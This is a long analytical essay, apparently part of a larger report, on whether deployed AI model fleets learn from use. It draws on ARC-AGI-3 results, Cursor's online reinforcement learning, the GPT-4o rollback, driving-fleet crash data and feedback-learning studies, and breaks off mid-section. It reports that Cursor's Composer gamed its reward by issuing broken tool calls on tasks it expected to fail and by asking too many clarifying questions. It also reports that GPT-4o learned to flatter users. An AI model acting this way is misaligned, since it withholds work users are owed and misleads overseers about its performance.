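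On the fast reading, the months of retraining made the models better at learning unfamiliar games, which is more valuable than skill at any one game. Every copy of GPT-6 Astra had that ability once OpenAI released it. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public before launch. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed 51.7% fewer. This puts *k*, the amount of experience a model needs relative to a person in the earlier calculation, at about one half for these games.

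That is better evidence than the comparison with Atari novices, because these games were new to both the people and GPT-6 Astra, and the model could not practise them in a simulator first. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had wrongly expected people to keep needing fewer actions than the models. It found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it uses about as many actions as a person.

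However, Patel, who argues for the slow reading, already accepts that models learn efficiently within a session. He objects that they can't store what they learn there in the weights, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. The result weakens a different skeptical claim, that each new kind of task needs its own training, as long as developers had not already trained the models on very similar games.

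#### Gains without new weights

Some of the improvement did not come from retraining. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score in July, it found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest parts.

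When OpenAI changed both settings, the same weights scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a larger jump, from 30.16% to 99.95%, after the company's developers ran Opus 5 in their own software. This gain would be less impressive if they had refined the software on the test games.

A company that makes such a discovery can apply it to every copy within days. Version histories mix these improvements with those from retraining. Unless somebody tests the old weights in the new software, people may credit the new weights with both.

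### Where the gains come from

A new version may be better because the developer trained it on records of use, wrote practice tasks for it, used more computing power or found a better training method. Only the first is learning from the fleet's own experience.

Usage records probably don't explain the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% or more, all released within eleven weeks of each other. These companies do not share weights or customer records, and few customers are likely to have wanted help with wordless puzzles on a coloured grid.

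Practice tasks are more plausible, because the foundation believes that developers' models had already benefited from them on its two earlier tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a possible method. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public examples, has it solve them, checks the answers with a program and trains it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, the model has probably practised something similar to the hidden test puzzles. The foundation found a clue in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in the earlier tests' number code for colours, although nobody had told it the code or named the test.

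The foundation concluded that hidden tests should differ substantially from any public examples. OpenAI writes that the settings it used for GPT-6 Astra do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That statement is about the software around the model, so it doesn't establish what the model practised on.

Skill at the earlier puzzles has not carried over far. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same tests. This fits Millidge's view that models acquire the skills developers prepare them for. It could also mean that the new games need abilities only the strongest models have, such as keeping track of a plan over hundreds of moves.

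#### What developers disclose

Developers explain the gains between releases only in general terms. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training, on very large datasets), reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments". It does not say how much each contributed. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists scores, prices and uses, but not the reasons for the improvement.

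OpenAI is more open about user feedback when a change concerns the model's manner. It says GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Two weeks after that release, it issued another update to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Users can judge tone as they read, so their reactions are useful evidence of it, but they are worse judges of whether a proof is correct. The company relied on mental health experts for a change in how the model responds to people in distress.

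Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, before Fable 5.1 came out. If that cutoff covers everything Anthropic trained on, nothing users did with Fable 5.1 can have contributed to Fable 5.2. The median gain of 31% of the remaining gap must then have come from something else, perhaps older records that Anthropic had not used before or better training on the same material.

The pattern of gains also suggests that fleets don't learn mainly from use. If they did, they should improve most at things users often ask for. But GPT-6 Astra made one of its largest gains at converting printed string quartets into digital notation, where its score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1. On a test of professional health questions, a far more common use, its score rose only from 60.5% to 63.4%. This evidence is weak because notation is also easier to check. A program can compare the notes with a correct copy,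 whereas a record of a health conversation rarely shows whether the advice worked.

Gains from one release to the next therefore do not by themselves show that a fleet learns from use. To test whether it does, a developer could train the same model with and without the records, using equal computing power, and give both versions the same tests. The source of the gains matters less to those who regard the whole company as the learner.

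### Faster progress on tests, and shortfalls at work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

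Anthropic's releases have become only slightly more frequent, if at all. If progress has doubled in speed while the average interval has gone from ten weeks to eight, each release now brings about 1.6 times as much improvement (2 × 8/10). If the interval is unchanged, each brings twice as much. These figures are rough because the periods don't match exactly, but most of the acceleration seems to come from larger improvements per release.

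METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research. Copies of today's model can improve the next one by writing code and running experiments, even if the developer never trains on customer conversations. This supports the prediction, on the fast reading, that AI-assisted research will speed up progress. It does not show that a model now needs fewer examples to learn a new job, which is the point the skeptics' case depends on.

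In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own operations and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

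METR's result and Epoch AI's are compatible. A model can improve quickly and still fall short of what an employer needs, especially if the improvement is measured on tasks with clear instructions and the employer's tasks require judgement about what is worth doing. Skeptics can reasonably cite Epoch AI's study as evidence that high test scores don't make a model a competent colleague. But the study compared models at one moment, so it can't show how fast they are approaching that standard. It also didn't establish whether the models failed because they lacked local knowledge, which an employee would pick up over several months at Epoch AI, or general judgement, which a developer might improve for every customer at once.

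Comparing two models gives a reason to be careful with gains measured on benchmarks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, but on a set of real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead.

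## Systems that learn between major versions: shared notes, five-hour retraining and driving fleets

If the models in Epoch AI's tests lacked local knowledge, they might be able to gain it before the next major version. Software can pass written notes from one copy of a model to another within seconds, and a few companies retrain their models every few hours. Makers of self-driving cars have published several years of results from fleets that share one driving system. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that sell these products.

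### Notes passed from copy to copy

Saved notes like the one about refunds can be short reminders, which go into the context window at the start of every session. They can also be longer documentation, which stays on disk for later copies to search. The only lag before copies can use a note is the time until the next session begins.

Reminders take up space in the context window that the copy also needs for its work. Suppose a copy has a window of one million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of reminders after each one, it adds 10,000 tokens a day and fills the other half in 50 days.

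Leading developers release a new version every eight to ten weeks, so this copy would run out of room at about the time the next version came out. The new version could start with the copy's reminders, delete any its training already covered and condense the rest. Ten thousand tokens, or roughly 7,500 words, is also a lot to write in a day. A copy that wrote a tenth as much would have room for 500 days.

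Sharing fills the space much faster. If 100 copies at one firm add reminders to the same file, each at the original rate, they write a million tokens a day and fill the half-window in 12 hours. A large group of copies therefore has to keep most of its knowledge in searchable documents, and each copy has to detect when it needs to search them.

Writing a useful note is also hard, because the copy has to judge what a fresh copy would not know and how it would react to being told. For example, some models bring up saved notes in conversations where they are irrelevant. A developer could train models to write and use notes better. One copy would complete a task and write notes, and a second copy would receive those notes with another task. The developer would reward the results of both, minus a penalty for length. Some of the second tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also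 learns when to ignore a note.

#### The saxophone objection

Patel doubts that notes can replace learning on the job. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he imagines a teacher who gives each pupil one attempt at the saxophone. When the pupil makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the pupils write the notes themselves. Patel argues that no number of pupils could produce a text that let a beginner play well at the first try, and that at some point the experience has to reach the brain, or in a model's case the weights.

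Patel has run into this in his own work. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result, its next suggestions are good, but by the end of the session it has lost what it learned about his style. The coding tool Claude Code condenses long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with the model, because the summary left out the reason for it.

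The analogy is weaker for models than for musicians, because what a model learns within a session comes from material in its context. Patel's model improved when his rewritten paragraph was added to its context. If software loaded both the bad draft and the rewrite into the next session, the new copy would have the same evidence as the old one. A saxophonist can't pass on trained lips and fingers this way. In Patel's examples, the learning is lost because the record is thrown away or summarised badly, which better software could partly prevent.

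The results on ARC-AGI-3 support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra did far better when the software kept the model's private reasoning as well as its saved notes. The notes had clearly left out something important, but the software could store it.

Patel's objection still holds for skills that need more examples than a context window can hold. A complete record of one long task may take up half a million tokens, so a copy can't reload a year of such tasks. Notes work best when the model can already do the job and lacks only a fact, a preference or a procedure. For example, the note "Refunds go against the purchase" is enough only for a model that can already do bookkeeping.

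In a comment under the 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks simple fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a small set of examples), with a little reinforcement learning, would probably solve the podcast tasks Patel describes, and that no company has yet made this easy to use. He also thinks that models fail at most useful tasks for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job.

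### Retraining a coding tool every few hours

The company behind the code editor Cursor changes the weights themselves several times a day. It began with Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they used Tab's more than 400 million daily requests to train the model.

A programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so Cursor quickly knows whether it was welcome. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

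0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same number of requests, they therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they used to accept 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49, down from 70. That makes the tool much less distracting, mostly because the model learned when to show nothing, but these figures are little evidence that it became better at writing code.

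#### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint of Tab and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per step. The hurry comes from the training method, which estimates how to change the weights from this average:

∇J = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here *J* is the model's average reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*. *R* is the reward it received, and ∇ is the change in the weights that would increase a quantity fastest. Training makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one.

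The average has to cover actions the current model takes, which researchers call on-policy data. Suppose Tab often proposes deleting a line, programmers reject this, and after an update it proposes moving the line instead. The old records contain thousands of reactions to deletions but none to moves. More training on those records would push the model further from deletions without showing whether moves are better. Cursor can find out only by releasing the new version and watching what programmers do.

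A developer that retrains every few months can use old records in other ways, for example by training the model to imitate the sessions that went well. But it can't make many small updates and check how users respond after each one.

#### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, writes and edits whole programs on request. Cursor had trained it mainly on simulated programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer who gives the instructions and judges the result. In March 2026 they described a cycle that uses real programmers instead:

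1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software turns the responses into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates how the rewards should change all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to make sure that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
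5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

All this takes about five hours. Cursor then compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements are real but small. If users previously kept 80% of the edits, and the first figure is a relative change, they would now keep about 82%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles produced these gains, so we can't calculate a rate of learning. The measures are also close to what the training rewards. A user may keep an edit that contains a hidden fault, and a shorter wait, though welcome, doesn't show greater skill.

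The short cycle still had an advantage over a long one, because Cursor could correct its own mistakes quickly. Composer found two ways to earn reward without doing better work:

- To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor used to discard sessions with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor began to count these calls as failures.
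- Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more to exploit in a live product than in a simulation, but that exploits are harder to get away with because real users want their work done. Each attempt then reveals a flaw to fix. The clarifying questions only partly fit this argument, because the company's monitoring caught them, and a user who receives one sensible question can't tell that the model now asks too many.

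### When a whole fleet changes for the worse

Such a fault got past the tests in the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. That version was also an update between major versions. OpenAI had made five large changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May, or about one every ten weeks.

The April update changed the use of feedback, the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new reward for thumbs-up ratings probably made this worse, since people tend to like being agreed with. In some cases the model's memory of a user also added to the flattery.

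OpenAI's trial with a small group of users could easily miss this kind of fault. The company judged the model by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trial partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. It had no test designed to detect flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback without considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan and regret it a month later.

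About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and it had the same default personality for all of them. A human adviser with the same fault would have misled only their own clients, and other advisers could have contradicted the bad advice. ChatGPT users who opened a new conversation for a second opinion got it from a copy with the same weights. The shared weights also made the repair quick, because OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone at once.

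OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, to test for flattery, and to let volunteers try some versions early. Because the company had made several changes at once, measuring how much of the flattery came from user feedback would require a controlled experiment.

### Driving fleets and the 20-hour teenager

Patel's teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Driving fleets have covered far more miles, and their crash records can be compared with those of human drivers.

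Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person watches the road and remains responsible. Owners drove 6 million miles with it in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati (2026). Electrek reports that by late April 2026 they were adding about 29 million miles a day, twice as many as in January. Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026) gives a total of more than 27.5 billion kilometres by November 2026, or about 17 billion miles, which equals the practice driving of 28 million teenagers at about 600 miles each.

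Waymo says its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is about as much practice as 450,000 teenagers get when learning to drive, and the fleet covers more than 4 million such miles a week.

The companies develop the driving software centrally and send it out in releases. The cars don't retrain their own networks as they drive, and Waymo reviews the safety of each candidate release before approving it. Anything learned from one car's driving therefore reaches the fleet only through a release, as with a chatbot.

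#### Does the fleet get safer as it drives more?

Waymo publishes its number of crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault, and estimates how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first row of the table comes from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The other two come from successive editions of Waymo's safety data.

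| Data up to | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% fewer |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo was already far safer than human drivers after 7 million driverless miles, and its lead has not grown since, though it has now driven 38 times as far. Because these rates are cumulative, a recent improvement might not show in them. Subtracting the December figures from the June figures leaves about 60 injury crashes in the latest 100 million miles, or 0.6 per million. But the human benchmark for those miles was also lower, at about 3.5 per million, so Waymo's rate was 83% below it, about the same gap as before.

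This doesn't mean the fleet has stopped learning. Waymo has moved into new cities in the meantime and, since 2023, has changed how it calculates the human benchmark. There may also be few injury crashes left that better driving could prevent. Nearly half of those remaining are front-to-rear collisions, and some of these are presumably other drivers running into a Waymo. The software has more influence on collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes compared with a benchmark of 404.

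For crashes with serious injuries, Waymo's advantage rose from 92% to 95% in the first half of 2026. Both figures imply a total of about three such crashes, so the fleet seems to have had none in the latest 100 million miles. At its earlier rate, the chance of having none over that distance would be about one in six.

Tesla's record also shows a modest improvement. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives 5.11 million miles of FSD driving per major collision in November 2025, and Teslarati gives 5.30 million in February 2026, about 4% more. The two figures probably cover overlapping periods, which would hide some of any recent change. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports a statistically significant fall in non-highway collisions between 2024 and 2025.

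Comparing FSD with human driving is harder, because FSD's figures are for a machine supervised by a person. Tesla reports one major collision per 2.18 million miles for owners driving themselves with the car's active safety features on, so FSD's rate is less than half of theirs. But Tesla attributes FSD's safety partly to the supervising driver's ability to take over. It also acknowledges that its comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic or time of day. Drivers may also prefer to switch FSD on when the road is easy.

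Tesla has much less evidence for driving without supervision. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, July 2026) reports the company's claim about its own taxis. At the rate Waymo estimates for human drivers in Austin, people would average about 1.2 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, with a more than 25% chance of having none. Tesla has since announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether this includes supervised trips.

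The amount of driving data alone has therefore not determined which fleet drives better. Tesla has gathered dozens of times as many miles as Waymo, but Waymo has far more experience of driving with nobody at the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, once suggested that 6 billion miles of data would be enough for safe unsupervised driving and later raised this to about 10 billion, according to Electrek. Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion in May but still could not drive unsupervised everywhere. Sensors, the choice of cities and the training method presumably matter too, and most of Tesla's additional miles may resemble those it already had.

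#### What the fleet has that the teenager lacks

The teenager's 20 hours and the fleet's millions of miles lead to different levels of skill. After 20 hours, a teenager can drive but is still a novice. Waymo's cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as the average for all drivers in the area, most of whom have years of practice. The 7 million miles behind Waymo's first result equal the practice of 12,000 teenagers, but that figure isn't a measurement of *k*, the amount of experience a model needs relative to a person. It leaves out earlier testing with a person at the wheel, and the fleet may not have needed all 7 million miles.

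The fleet's greatest advantage is its experience of rare events. Waymo describes 270 million miles as more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, which is about 900,000 miles per lifetime. At that rate, a person has about a 9% chance of ever meeting a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles, such as a mattress falling from a lorry just ahead, and usually has to react correctly the first time. Waymo's fleet meets such a hazard every two or three weeks, and Tesla's about three times a day. After the next release, every car can benefit from those encounters, including new cars. New human drivers learn of such hazards only from what others tell them.

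These figures don't measure everything a teenager can do. Waymo's safety results cover five metropolitan areas without much snow, and the company tests its cars in each new city before it opens there. A teenager who learned in Phoenix can drive to Denver, and would slow down on ice without having seen thousands of cars skid. Much of this ability comes from sixteen years of walking, cycling and watching things move.

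Developers also need a long time to confirm that a fleet has become better at avoiding crashes. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or between two and three a week. If a new release reduced them by 20%, the company would need more than a year of driving with each version to clearly distinguish the improvement from chance. Developers therefore need to measure more frequent events. Tesla counts automatic emergency braking, harsh acceleration and sharp cornering, which all happen many times more often than collisions. These measures make faster learning possible if software that reduces these events also reduces crashes.

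### One objective, quick feedback and many repetitions

The fleets that learn from use have similar work, even though a code editor and a taxi have little else in common:

| Fleet | Shared objective | Quickest feedback | Amount of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Suggestions that programmers accept | Almost immediate | 400 million requests a day |
| Cursor Composer | Edits that programmers keep | Within an hour | Billions of tokens per cycle |
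| ChatGPT in April 2025 | Answers that users rate highly, among other aims | Almost immediate | 500 million users a week |
| Tesla FSD | Safe and smooth driving | Seconds, from events such as hard braking | 29 million miles a day |
| Waymo | Safe trips without a driver | Seconds, from similar events | 4 million miles a week |

Because every user wants roughly the same thing, the developer can pool all the records without one customer's lesson cancelling out another's. The quick feedback lets the developer connect a result with the action that caused it, and the repetitions make up for how little the model learns from each example. Nearly all of the fleet's work is relevant to the skill, so even a very high *k* may be tolerable in the earlier inequality.

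The bookkeeping correction has none of these advantages. Firms disagree about the right answer, a mistake may not come to light until the annual accounts, and one firm has few refunds. A note can handle the correction because it needs only one example and doesn't have to suit other firms. Even with these advantages, though, a fleet can learn the wrong thing. The GPT-4o update had a common objective, instant ratings and an enormous number of users, but the model learned to flatter them.

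Cursor is trying to make its method work when feedback is slower. Composer's users now usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, because the user would judge a finished piece of work. Records of tasks longer than the five-hour cycle would no longer be fully on-policy.

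Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would partly address Patel's complaint that these products teach every user's copy the same thing. Getting enough data would be difficult, because Cursor finds that its training signal is noisy and needs large batches. A firm that accounts for a thousandth of Composer's use would take 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months, to produce as much data as the whole fleet produces in one five-hour cycle. Unless its version can learn from far fewer examples, the firm would wait about as long for one improvement to that version as it now waits for two or three major releases.

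## Controlled experiments on learning from users

Researchers can isolate what a model learns from its users by training it on a fixed set of interactions and testing it before and after. They have mostly done this with models that have half a billion to 14 billion weights, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than Patel estimates for the leading models.

### Training on the user's next message

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last answer, and a model can usually act on it within the session. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to change the weights. Their method is a form of self-distillation, like those that Patel and Trajectory describe, but the extra context is simply what the user wrote next:

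1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The software shows the model the same request again, this time with the user's reply attached as guidance. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes through its old answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token if it had known what the user would say.
3. The software compares these probabilities with the original ones.
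4. Training makes a token more likely if the user's reply raised its probability, and less likely if the reply lowered it.

The lesson for each token is

A = ln(p_after / p_before)

where p_before is the token's original probability and p_after is its probability in the light of the reply. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma from 60% to 5%, then *A* is about −2.5, and training will strongly discourage the model from continuing after "yes". The word "yes" itself might go from 90% to 95%, which gives a value of about 0.05 and leaves it almost unchanged. If the user had asked an unrelated question instead, all the values would have been close to zero.

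The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with older OpenAI models. Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations from a filtered version, which keeps the roughly 3% of conversations with signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. They then repeated the experiment with 14,000 conversations chosen at random.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, filtered | Qwen3-8B, filtered | Qwen3-8B, random |
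|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

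Two versions of a third model, Olmo3-7B, gained less than two points on every test. The improvements were mostly small, but the models' other skills suffered little, and filtering clearly helped. The users' reactions also mattered far more than the answers they were reacting to. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Weaker models had written some of those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

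This is somewhat encouraging for developers with long retraining cycles, whose records always come from an older version of the model. The WildChat conversations came from entirely different models than the ones being trained, but the new models still learned something from the users' reactions.

#### Learning one user's taste

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained a model on a single user's reactions. Another model played a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge with the same preferences chose the trained Qwen3-4B's answers over the original model's more than 85% of the time, rising to more than 95% after 200 interactions. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 interactions without losing the earlier ones.

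Fifty interactions is far fewer than Patel's argument suggests. But the model could already write short, casual answers and only had to learn when to do so. The original model performed similarly when the researchers described the user's taste in its instructions, so a saved note would have worked about as well. Learning a new skill from 50 interactions would be much stronger evidence against Patel.

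The method also has no standard of its own for what counts as a good answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, it amounts to maximising the user's satisfaction, the same goal that led GPT-4o to flatter people. They warn that users' replies may reward misleading answers, and that the method cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model.

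### What a user's correction is worth

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much information corrections contain. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without feedback from a simulated user. They repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

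| Model making the revision | Planted errors fixed, without → with feedback | Real complaints resolved, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% → 96% | 70% → 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% → 78% | 26% → 53% |

Gemini, the stronger model, needed user feedback less, but feedback still resolved about one real complaint in five that it couldn't resolve alone. The figures for real complaints are rough because the software that checked them agreed only weakly with a human reviewer. The models revised their answers within a session, so the experiment shows what feedback contains but doesn't measure how much of it models would retain after training.

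Some corrections are unsuitable for a whole fleet. Before this test, the researchers used software to filter out feedback that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe the user had already asked for. Only 47.9% of the feedback would have been useful to everyone asking the same question. Training on all of it would teach the model to apply some users' preferences to others, such as by giving vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

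Developers may also fail to notice when such lessons work. In some of the real cases, only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint. An AI judge comparing it with the revision made without feedback preferred it in 34% of these cases when Gemini had written both, and in 54% when Qwen had. Judges tended to miss the same problems that models couldn't fix without feedback. A company that relies on AI judges could therefore reject a version that its users would prefer.

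#### Keeping a lesson where it belongs

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* offers a way to use both kinds of correction. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into separate points and sort them by their relation to the original task:

- A **Fix** is something every fully correct answer must satisfy, such as getting a fact right.
- A **Spec** is a compatible refinement that a correct answer could leave out, such as an analogy with a kitchen.
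- A **Null** is a point with nothing reliable to learn from, such as a request for an unrelated poem.

They then train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The first learns the Fixes and applies them to every answer. The second learns from the Specs. It takes the task and the first adapter's answer as input, and either leaves the answer alone or requests a specific change.

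Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points in real feedback as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls, so only about a fifth belonged in the model's default behaviour. Separating the three types improved results on MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9, and the larger Ministral3-14B's rose from 49.8 to 53.2. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, self-distillation on the whole message, gave 49.6 for Qwen and 48.7 for Ministral. When Li and colleagues taught Ministral both Fixes and Specs as default behaviour, it scored 51.1, about two points below the full method.

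The misread date format from the bookkeeping example would be a Fix, and the firm's refund rule would be a Spec. But the second adapter can apply a Spec only if something in the task shows that it is relevant. If two firms send identical-looking invoices but treat refunds differently, the adapter cannot determine which firm's rule to apply, so the copy still needs a saved note.

Real users were also much less helpful than simulated ones. Li and colleagues counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, identified the problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97% of tasks and real users on about 50%. Results from simulated users, including most results on learning over long periods, may therefore be too optimistic.

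### A year of nightly updates

Most of these studies update a model once or twice. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) covers small models that trained every night for between two weeks and a year. Each of the 127 runs, which the paper calls lives, began with a fresh copy of Qwen3 that served one simulated user.

In most of the experiments, the model worked in WebShop, an imitation online shop. It handled 30 shopping requests a day, searching for products and either buying one or giving up. Each night it trained an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted, along with some recent lessons from earlier nights. It was then tested on 50 requests it never trained on and scored out of 100. Its starting score was about 13.

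The lives differed mainly in the judge. Kongsilp compared five kinds, as well as lives with no training:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true outcome | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user gave, read without error | 42 |
| Self | The model's own view of its work | 27 |
| Both | The model's own view, after hearing the user | 23 |
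| Sense | A separate model that reads only the user's side | 40, 23 and 45 for three successive versions |
| None | No training | 14 |

The scores for the sense come from later experiments. Its second and third versions faced a more realistic user, who sometimes gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without comment.

#### Improvement, then decay

At first, the models that judged themselves learned as fast as those judged by the oracle. By day 7 they averaged 55, or 45 if they also heard the user. By day 14 all of them had fallen below their own day-7 scores. In a separate run, Kongsilp ran five new lives for a year, in which the model judged itself after hearing the user. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. A model judged by the oracle scored 61 on day 365, so a year of nightly training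 doesn't by itself ruin a model. Adapters designed to protect old learning did not prevent the decline.

Byrnes predicted this pattern for models that learn from their own conclusions. But Kongsilp can't be sure of the cause, because the self-judging models also got second attempts at failed tasks and trained on comparisons between good and bad attempts, while the oracle's models did neither.

#### Polite failures

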